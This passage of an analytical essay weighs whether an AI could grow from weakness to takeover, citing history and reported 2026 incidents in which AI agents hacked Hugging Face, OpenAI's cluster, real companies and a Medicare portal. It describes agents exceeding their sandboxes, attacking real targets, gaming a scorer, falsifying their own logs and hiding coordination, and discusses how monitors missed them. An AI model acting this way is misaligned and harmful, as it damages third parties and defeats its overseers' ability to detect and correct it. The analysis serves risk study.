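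He thinks the delay defeats the stronger side. Its leaders and public expect a quick victory because their side is so much more powerful. As the war drags on, the leaders have to send more troops or admit they were wrong, and support for the war falls.

The political scientist Andrew Mack offered a different explanation in his 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. As Arreguín-Toft summarises it, only the weaker side is fighting for survival, so the stronger side's public or rival politicians eventually force it to give up. Arreguín-Toft objects that powerful countries often care a great deal about small wars. Britain, for example, believed that its hold on India depended on defeating two tiny Boer republics in South Africa. Also, if a difference in power always produced the same difference in determination, the weaker side's chances should not have risen over two centuries.

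But his theory explains only a small part of that rise. If the weaker side wins 24% of same-approach wars and 63% of opposite-approach wars, the change from 6% to 22% opposite approaches should have raised its overall success rate from about 26% to 33%. It actually rose from 12% to more than half. Something else must have changed, such as weapons, nationalism or foreign help. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), studied 286 insurgencies and attributed much of the rise to mechanised armies, whose soldiers have less contact with local people and learn less from them.

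The data have other problems. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. Many colonial and civil wars left no record of how many soldiers fought or what strategies they used. The percentages in the table imply only about 22 opposite-approach wars in two centuries, so the true success rate in such wars could easily be 20 points higher or lower than 63%. Weaker sides also didn't choose their strategies at random. A guerrilla army needs somewhere to hide and people willing to feed it, and these would help it whatever strategy it used.

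The measure of power also leaves out technology and wealth. Arreguín-Toft lists the Second Opium War and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 as defeats for the stronger side. China lost both, so it must have counted as the stronger side because of its enormous population, even though Britain, France and Japan had better ships and guns. These wars resemble Afonso's conquests more than a guerrilla victory, and they make the 30% figure hard to interpret.

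### Outlasting an invader

Even when guerrillas win, they usually beat an invader who can go home. American forces repeatedly beat North Vietnam's regular units in open battle, and the North then shifted more of its effort to guerrilla warfare and waited. The United States left in 1973, after the American public had turned against the war. Two years later North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam with a conventional army, but it never had to conquer the United States.

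An AI hiding on thousands of stolen computers might survive for years in the same way and be hard to remove. That would be a serious problem, but it would fall short of conquest. The AI also couldn't count on its opponents losing interest. Mack's argument suggests that people would fight much harder against an AI that threatened to replace them than Americans did over Vietnam, provided they realised in time what was at stake. But while the AI looked like an ordinary security problem, they might well decide that removing it wasn't worth the effort.

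If an AI became stronger than humanity, people would be the ones trying to outlast it. History is less encouraging in that case, because guerrilla war depends partly on the stronger side's restraint. Arreguín-Toft gives the example of the Murid War of 1830–59, in which Muslim fighters in the Caucasus attacked Russian columns and disappeared into the forests. The Russians eventually cut down enough of the forest to bring up heavy artillery and destroy the mountain strongholds. He thinks such methods can win wars but usually make it impossible to govern people afterwards, which wouldn't matter to an AI that didn't need anyone's cooperation.

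Guerrillas have fewer resources than their enemies and are often worse at conventional warfare. Some win by finding a weakness in their opponent's politics, so they are a partial example of an agent that wins despite being weak overall. Most don't become stronger than the country they fight, so we can learn very little from them about an intelligence explosion.

### The human rise over other animals

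People most often cite the rise of humans over other animals as an example of intelligence beating strength. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and he expects our fate to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but there are about eight billion people and only hundreds of thousands of chimpanzees and gorillas combined.

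The rise of humans is the closest thing in history to an initially weak agent outgrowing all its rivals. Early humans were few and physically unimpressive, and for a long time a lion had little reason to treat them differently from other prey. Their abilities then grew much faster than any other animal's. The gap became so large that other animals can't understand what is happening to them, and no human conquest has involved a gap close to that size.

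The timing supports the argument less well. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only around 12,000 years ago. For most of the time before that, they lived in small groups that didn't dominate the planet. Lions and gorillas also couldn't form an alliance against us. They didn't design the first humans, watch them grow up or control their food supply, as the developers of an AI control its electricity.

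In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead that people dominate other animals mainly because they learn from each other, so useful knowledge builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it all. In tests he describes, two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and cause and effect. The children were far better only at learning from someone who showed them what to do. This suggests that the ability to learn from others appears early and matters a great deal. But children keep developing for many years after that age, so adults may still be better than chimpanzees at solving problems alone.

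### Explorers who starved

Henrich draws evidence from European explorers who got into trouble where other people lived comfortably. Sir John Franklin took two ships and 129 men to the Canadian Arctic in 1845 with food for about three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island. The 105 men still alive in 1848 abandoned the ships that year, and all of them died. Inuit had lived in the region for centuries, hunting seals through holes in the ice and building snow houses. Starting in 1903, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and brought his ship safely through the Northwest Passage.

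The comparison isn't perfect, since Amundsen had six companions, and even expert hunters might have struggled to feed 105 men there. Group size doesn't explain the deaths of Robert Burke and William Wills in Australia in 1861. On their way back from crossing the continent, they ran out of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke drove the Yandruwandha away by firing at them. He and Wills then made their own nardoo flour, but apparently didn't know how to prepare it properly. They grew weaker while eating large amounts of it, and both died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

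A group can also lose knowledge it already has. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, although both would have been very useful. They went without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from further south arrived and taught them how to make both.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a clever mind in an unfamiliar place can quickly work out whatever it needs. They are weaker evidence about a mind much more capable than ours, because the explorers and the locals had the same kind of brain. A group of chimpanzees wouldn't have survived on King William Island even with Inuit teachers. Intelligence and culture depend on each other, and the comparison with animals can't show how much more intelligence would help a mind that already had access to all of our culture.

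Modern AI systems are in roughly that position, because their developers train them on much of what people have written. Such an AI starts with far more knowledge than Franklin had about the Arctic. But rival AIs can learn from the same books, so this knowledge gives no single project a lead. An AI would also need some knowledge that isn't in any book. Engineers in a chip factory learn many of their skills from each other on the job, just as King had to learn from the Yandruwandha. An AI hiding from people would have trouble asking them to teach it.

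## Current AI systems against people and organisations

An AI that can't make or steal what it needs could try to persuade people to provide it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current systems are, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

### Arguing with strangers

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person trying to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

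The researchers tried hard to give the human side a chance. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

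| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a slightly different calculation, so that row doesn't add up to the same total as the others.)

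The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The more claims a persuader made, the more opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. When limited to the debaters' speed and length, the AI made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters.

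In Bostrom's terms, this is an advantage in speed, not quality. With any one listener it is already close to its limit, because the AI replied almost at once and the other person's reading and typing set the pace. A model that wrote a thousand times faster would have gained little more in that conversation, but it could talk to many more people at the same time, which no human debater can do.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

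The effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 people from the opinion experiments to rate the proposals again, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

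These results bear on the third claim in the chain, that the agent turns ability into power. Patel argued that power comes mostly from authority and trust. The AI had no authority over the participants and had never spoken to them before, yet it changed their minds more than experts did. But a lasting shift of two points is far from obedience, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than giving away a password. The participants had also volunteered for these conversations, whereas an AI acting on its own would first have to find people willing to spend 14 minutes with it.

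A small project would not necessarily benefit most, either. The researchers used models from several large companies, so two rival campaigns could both use them. Hackenburg and colleagues think the richest users could gain influence, or the companies that build the models and decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer ones.

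### A simulated attack on a company

An attacker can break into a computer without winning anyone's trust. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first model to take over the whole network. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten.

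In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, an attacker who finishes three times in ten succeeds at 96.3% of steps, and one who finishes six times in ten succeeds at 98.4%.

A watchful defender benefits from the same arithmetic. If each step also carries a 5% risk of being detected and removed from the network, the attacker's chance of finishing falls from 60% to about 12%. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also gave the models access to the network and instructed them to attack. It therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside.

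AISI's tests are good evidence that AI abilities are improving fast. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, but Mythos Preview has since completed 73% of them. People at the AI companies oversaw those gains, though, so the tests can't show that an AI could have improved that much by itself.

The results also suggest that such a gain is hard to keep from rivals. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If so, Anthropic's lead in this area lasted a couple of months at most.

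### The break-in at Hugging Face

Developers use the term *AI agent* for a model that carries out a task on its own with tools such as a web browser. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which they had to find and use flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. It had also accidentally given some of them impossible tasks.

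Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data.

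The agents used previously unknown flaws and login details that some Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

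Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts picked it up. Staff then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. At that point they didn't know whose agents had attacked them.

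Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked requests containing real attack commands. AI helped the defenders only after they switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

OpenAI's security team received an alert about its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company locked away the experimental model behind most of the attack and paused one kind of training for the models it intended to release. On 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind.

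### Working together

The attack is the best real test so far of Sotala's idea that copies of an AI might cooperate better than people. Each attacking agent ran on one of two models. The agents divided the work, shared their tools and waited when another agent asked them to. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time.

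The cooperation had limits. Agents duplicated each other's work, ignored requests to pause and sometimes interfered with each other. Several refused to join because they recognised the attack as unethical, and some took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly took part.

This lends limited support to Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would combine against people. The agents shared a developer, often faced the same impossible test, and were not trying to defeat anyone. AIs from rival companies with different tasks would have less reason to help each other.

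### Three companies and a health portal

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model broke into a real organisation in six of the 141,006 test runs in which it could have reached the internet.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests left them online. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. At some point in each run, it identified the company as real but continued the attack.

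Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 computers. One belonged to a security company that checks such software, and the model used credentials it collected there to get further into the company's systems. The third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

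On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. The agent found a way round the block and opened files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that these files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence the agent had opened patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and decided to move the data off the old website.

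The table covers only the five victims described in more detail above, but there were others. In July, OpenAI's agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Axios reports that Meta has said its models also hacked real systems during testing.

| Victim | Date of the break-in | When the victim found out | When the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | April 2026 onwards | Two learned of it only when Anthropic told them; Anthropic had not yet reached the third | 24 July |
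| Medicare statistics website (OpenAI) | 18 June | 10 September, when OpenAI told it | 11 August |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | By 16 July | 20 July |

### Skilled work on the wrong problem

The July attack was also a long task at which the agents failed. They were trying to pass ExploitGym, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, even for the impossible tests. But they concluded from ExploitGym's published description that the scorer would also check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. They spent the next several days trying to defeat that check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

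OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hundreds of agents broke into a company to solve a problem that didn't exist, and OpenAI says their scores didn't improve.

Lee's essay would lead us to expect this from good engineers who are bad strategists. The incident also shows how copies share mistakes. An agent that doubted the second check could have submitted its answer and been right, but other agents had filled the message board with the same wrong idea.

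Mythos 5 had similar trouble with a task that most adults could finish in a few minutes. It needed an account to upload its software, the account required an email address, and getting an email address seemed to require a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways to get money for one, all of which failed. It eventually found an email provider that didn't ask for a number.

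Early in the run, it reasoned that uploading the software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then wrongly decided the internet was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

These failures are no reason to feel safe, because the systems that misjudged the test and the date still got into real companies, and they might already have had the technical skill to carry out a better plan. But to keep what it has gained, an agent needs to get money and accounts and judge people well, and on this evidence current systems are much worse at those things than at breaking in.

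### Borrowed machines

The agents owned nothing, but they used a great deal of computing power, so these incidents don't show attackers with few resources defeating rich organisations. OpenAI paid for all the machines that ran its tens of thousands of agents, and it says the agents behind the attack used an extremely large amount of reasoning. In Sotala's example, an AI has to steal 350,000 home computers to run 12,000 copies of itself, which is fewer than the number of agents OpenAI ran willingly.

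By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly for that reason and partly because the agents had found little of use. To carry on after its run ended, an agent would have needed a copy of the model and powerful machines elsewhere. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but this does not mean they ran copies of the model there. OpenAI's summary of the incident mentions stolen credentials, code and data, but no stolen model. Anthropic explicitly says that none of its models copied itself out.

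People also created much of the opportunity. OpenAI had switched off many of its normal safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later repeated the tests with the instructions and software used in its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic's models got in through a connection that should not have existed, using basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

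The models in the Anthropic cases come closest to being weak overall. They mistook the real world for a game and still got past professionals who had left something unsecured. They were not exploiters in the strict sense, because nobody had trained them against those companies. Their success is better evidence that many organisations have easily exploited flaws than that the models are highly capable.

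The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence than AISI's simulation because this network had defenders. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, first in the software meant to contain them and then in Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team removed the agents within days, but the agents had already reached machines in several of its clusters.

No agent in these incidents started out weak and overtook its opponents by improving itself. The agents at OpenAI became more effective as a group by sharing what they found, but their underlying models stayed the same during those five days. So the incidents don't test the growth loop at the centre of the classic argument.

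### Access that did not last

Anthropic found no sign that any of its models had a goal of its own. Each was trying to complete the exercise it had been given, just as the agent in Australia was looking for statistics. Some of the agents at OpenAI, however, stopped working on their own tests and started collecting credentials, access and information because these might be useful to the group later. Of all the incidents, this came closest to an attempt to gain power for its own sake.

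Even then, the agents were seeking control only over a test. They gained administrator access, which allows almost anything on a network, but they held it for days and lost it when their runs ended or the owners replaced the credentials. The third claim in the chain is that ability can be turned into power. The break-ins are evidence that the first step in doing so is easier than most people assumed, but they are not evidence about the later steps, because no agent seriously tried them.

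Readings of these events differ most on whether a more ambitious agent would have kept its access. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That would be right if the agents lacked only the wish to stay hidden and survive, because later models might have it. If they also lacked the ability, as Mythos 5's search for a phone number suggests, more attempts would probably fail before one succeeded. The incidents can't settle this, because an agent that isn't trying to survive can't show how well it would do so.

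### What nobody noticed

The fourth claim is that nobody stops the agent in time, and the defenders' record is poor. As far as we know, only one of the five victims in the table, Hugging Face, discovered the break-in itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will examine why government systems missed the Medicare break-in. The developers were slow too. OpenAI found that break-in after 54 days, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it then waited another 30 days before sending an email to a public mailbox. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest break-ins.

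This supports Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI plans in secret until it is ready, less strongly than it first appears to, because the agents mostly weren't hiding from people. Some did learn to falsify parts of the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer.

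OpenAI staff noticed the agents' activity several times. In late May, an internal team saw one agent using an early version of the message board and others getting online. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced it to the agents but decided there was no need to stop the tests. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared system so badly that it broke down. OpenAI cleaned it up and resumed the tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents were online again.

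The earlier calculation about repeated takeover attempts used a single probability for both noticing an AI and stopping it. But OpenAI's staff noticed signs several times before they stopped anything. An AI might not need much skill at deception if the people who see the signs don't understand them, or nobody with the authority to act hears about them.

The incidents also suggest that staying hidden gets harder as an attack grows. The small break-ins went undetected for months. The one large enough to threaten a company's main systems left more than 17,000 recorded events, and the victim found it within days. An AI that used its access to acquire money and machines and copy itself would have to leave far more traces than the agent that opened a few files of health statistics. This pattern is plausible, but five victims are too few to establish it.

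We also don't know how many break-ins and other incidents have gone undetected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

Several of the known cases came to light because companies checked their records after the attack on Hugging Face. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic started a review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a wider review of its own models' behaviour.

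They could do this because every agent had run on its developer's machines, which recorded its actions and often its reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. An AI running on stolen computers would leave its developer no such record, so its victims would have to find it from the traces it left on their own systems, as Hugging Face did.

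## Whether any AI system has pulled away from the rest

If one project can outgrow all the others, the signs should appear in the record of AI development over many years rather than in a break-in lasting a few days. Hanson and Yudkowsky made enough predictions in their long debate for us to check their views against that record.

### Scoring the debate of 2008

Nobody has built the self-improving AI that the two men argued about, so we can't yet say who was right about local takeoff. Most of their other predictions were about conditions that would make such a takeoff more or less likely.

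| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI programs or uploads? | AI programs | Uploads, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI projects find it easy to use each other's work? | No | Yes, once their designs converged | Hanson |
| Would human-level AI need enormous computing power? | No | Probably | Hanson |
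| Would AI need the knowledge people had already built up? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson, but disputed |
| Would AI come from a few big insights or many small ones? | About ten, perhaps only one or two | Mostly small ones | Disputed |

Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc. Lenat, who also wrote Eurisko, built Cyc because he thought AIs learned slowly for lack of knowledge. Hanson admired the project, while Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world. Today's language models do far more than Cyc without using its database. But Cyc's failure doesn't support the case for a small project pulling ahead, because the method that replaced it needed even more knowledge and far more hardware.

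Whether AI projects can use each other's work matters most here, because a project that starts small has to keep its improvements to itself to pull ahead. In 2008 every research group had its own kind of program, and Yudkowsky expected improvements to one to do little for the others. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on one. Nearly all leading AI systems now use the same design, a neural network called a *transformer*, so a better method for handling text often helps with images and speech too.

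Yudkowsky was partly right about what AIs learn, as opposed to how they learn it. Companies train most new models from scratch instead of adding to a rival's. Developers can merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers, but this generally works only if both started from the same partly trained network. But a rival can catch up without adding to another company's model or merging networks if it has the training method and enough machines.

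Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as clever as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. His defenders point out that running a mind takes much less computing power than training one. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading systems. This supports the defenders' point about running a mind, but those models were trained in large data centres, whereas the AI Yudkowsky had in mind would also do its learning and redesigning in the basement.

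Yudkowsky's defenders also argue that researchers in 2008 could have made a lot of progress on the machines they had if someone had given them today's papers. Yudkowsky has made a similar argument, attributing the recent reliance on huge computers to the limits of the researchers rather than to anything basic in computer science. Nobody can rerun history to check, but the people who made the progress needed much more hardware than he expected.

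The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems need human knowledge to improve quickly. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his view. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to be able to improve quickly without such knowledge. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, started by imitating human players, and language models learn from a large part of everything people have written. Language models seem the better guide because they are much more general than a Go program.

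Yudkowsky has also said that he underestimated how soon simple designs would become general. In a later discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, he said that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simpler architecture and handled more subjects than he had argued was possible. He thought this counted even more against Hanson, who he said had expected developers to train AI separately for many subjects. But it also counts against Yudkowsky's own picture of a sudden takeoff, because a fairly general AI appeared years before any AI could redesign itself, which gave rivals plenty of time to build their own.

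Hanson therefore did better on the questions that decide whether a small project could win, and Yudkowsky did better on what kind of AI would arrive first. This comparison depends a good deal on interpretation. For example, the transformer can support Yudkowsky's view because the idea is simple enough to describe on a page, or Hanson's because making it work well at a large scale took thousands of small improvements.

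### How long leaders stay ahead

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and Epoch's count in early July 2026. The typical leader held its position for about seven weeks.

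These leads look shorter than they were partly because the count treats each model separately, even when a company replaces its own leading model, as OpenAI did when o3-pro followed o3. Some changes in the lead may also be measurement error. In Epoch AI's figures, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, and o3 passed it 16 days later with 147.1. But Gemini's margin of error ran from 142.6 to 147.3, so we can't be sure that o3 was better.

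The index also can't include a model that only its developer can test. A laboratory could be further ahead than its released products suggest, and a project that planned to take over would have strong reason to keep its best model secret.

The spread of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a good test of whether one company can keep a big discovery to itself. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. They sped up the whole field, and the top score on the index has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 8 before April 2024. Yet OpenAI didn't pull away. Google DeepMind took the lead with its own reasoning model six and a half months later.

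Developers outside the leading companies aren't far behind either. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. (At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the lag depends somewhat on how you measure it.) Epoch AI also reports that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models four to 14 months behind.

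These figures are strong evidence against the second claim in the chain, that rivals don't share the gain, at least for the methods developers have used so far. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did most of the research, because a seven-week lead could then be a much bigger advantage.

### The basement and the data centre

AI has had one famous success that looks like a small team pulling ahead of the field. In 2012, three researchers trained an image-recognition program called AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards, and it won a major competition by a wide margin. But AlexNet could only label pictures, other researchers quickly copied its methods, and Google bought the team's company the following year.

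The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That is more than a thousandfold every five years. In 2024, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went to work other than final training runs, mainly experiments. A company that copies a finished method can skip many of the experiments needed to discover it.

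The same paper uses an estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 15 points on Epoch's index. A project with equally good methods but a thousandth of the leader's computing power would therefore score about 45 points lower. At the recent rate of progress, it would be more than three years behind.

Better methods may help small projects less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, estimate that new methods for the first stage of training cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models, but only 1.5 a year in small ones. At those rates, the computing power needed would fall about 98-fold for the largest models over five years, and less than 8-fold for small ones. This could be partly because researchers with big machines look for methods that suit those machines. If so, there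 might still be useful methods for small machines that no one has found.

### How much AI contributes to AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable, but that AI is already speeding up the company's work. Most figures for such speed-ups come from the AI companies themselves.

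| What it measures | Who produced the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code that each engineer adds per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| Staff members' own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity | Anthropic | About 4 times |
| How often AI makes a better research decision than a human researcher | Anthropic | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview |
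| Share of research computing spent running AI for coding | OpenAI | Rose 100-fold in six months |
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain | METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding code | Epoch AI | About 2% in spring 2025, 8% in spring 2026 |

None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Eight times as many lines of code may not be eight times as useful, especially if an AI writes longer programs than a person would. OpenAI's figure measures the company's spending on AI assistance, not what it gets in return, and a 100-fold rise is easier from a very low starting point.

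People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. A 2025 METR experiment found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff is very likely too high. Epoch AI's figure doesn't rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, but it covers only one piece of software, and hiring better programmers could have had the same effect.

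The figures are good evidence that AI now helps with AI research and that the help is growing. But this help had not noticeably accelerated progress on the index. Epoch describes the rise since September 2024 as a straight line. Because each one-point rise stands for the same percentage increase in computing power, a straight line means exponential growth in the underlying inputs, but a runaway feedback loop should make the line bend upwards.

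### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close AI is to speeding up its own progress without extra people or hardware. Their condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1

Here *r* measures how much an increase in research effort eventually improves the efficiency of AI methods. By the paper's estimate, effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The 6.5 is how many points a model gains on Epoch's index when its methods become 2.7 times as efficient. The remaining number, *u*, is how much more research gets done for each extra point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

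To estimate *u*, they take the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. This gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, which is well below 15%.

With *u* at 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. So if a company increases its research effort by 1%, its methods eventually become 1% more efficient, its AI gets slightly better, and the better AI adds another 0.56% to the research effort. The next round adds 0.32%. These additions are useful, but each is smaller than the last because the product is below 1, so the total increase levels off at about 2.3%.

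The answer depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If productivity had only doubled, *u* would be about 4%. But one estimate listed in the paper is that methods become ten times as efficient each year, not three. That would make *r* about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. *u* may also have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of the 16 points, *u* would now be about 17%.

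The economists think *u* is probably rising. Their calculation suggests that the loop had probably not become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but it doesn't reliably measure how far away that is. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and better methods, would triple by 2029. Skilled amateur forecasters gave 8%.

Even a self-sustaining loop might mainly improve skills whose results a computer can check. It could speed up AI research without making the AI much better at running a business or judging people, which would fit Lee's idea of a good engineer that is a bad strategist. The AI might therefore gain ability quickly and still struggle to turn it into power.

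### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

All this evidence comes from language models and the methods around them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this is the wrong place to look. He doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence, however much hardware and engineering developers add. He expects someone to discover a different algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, and a small group to take it from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence within two years.

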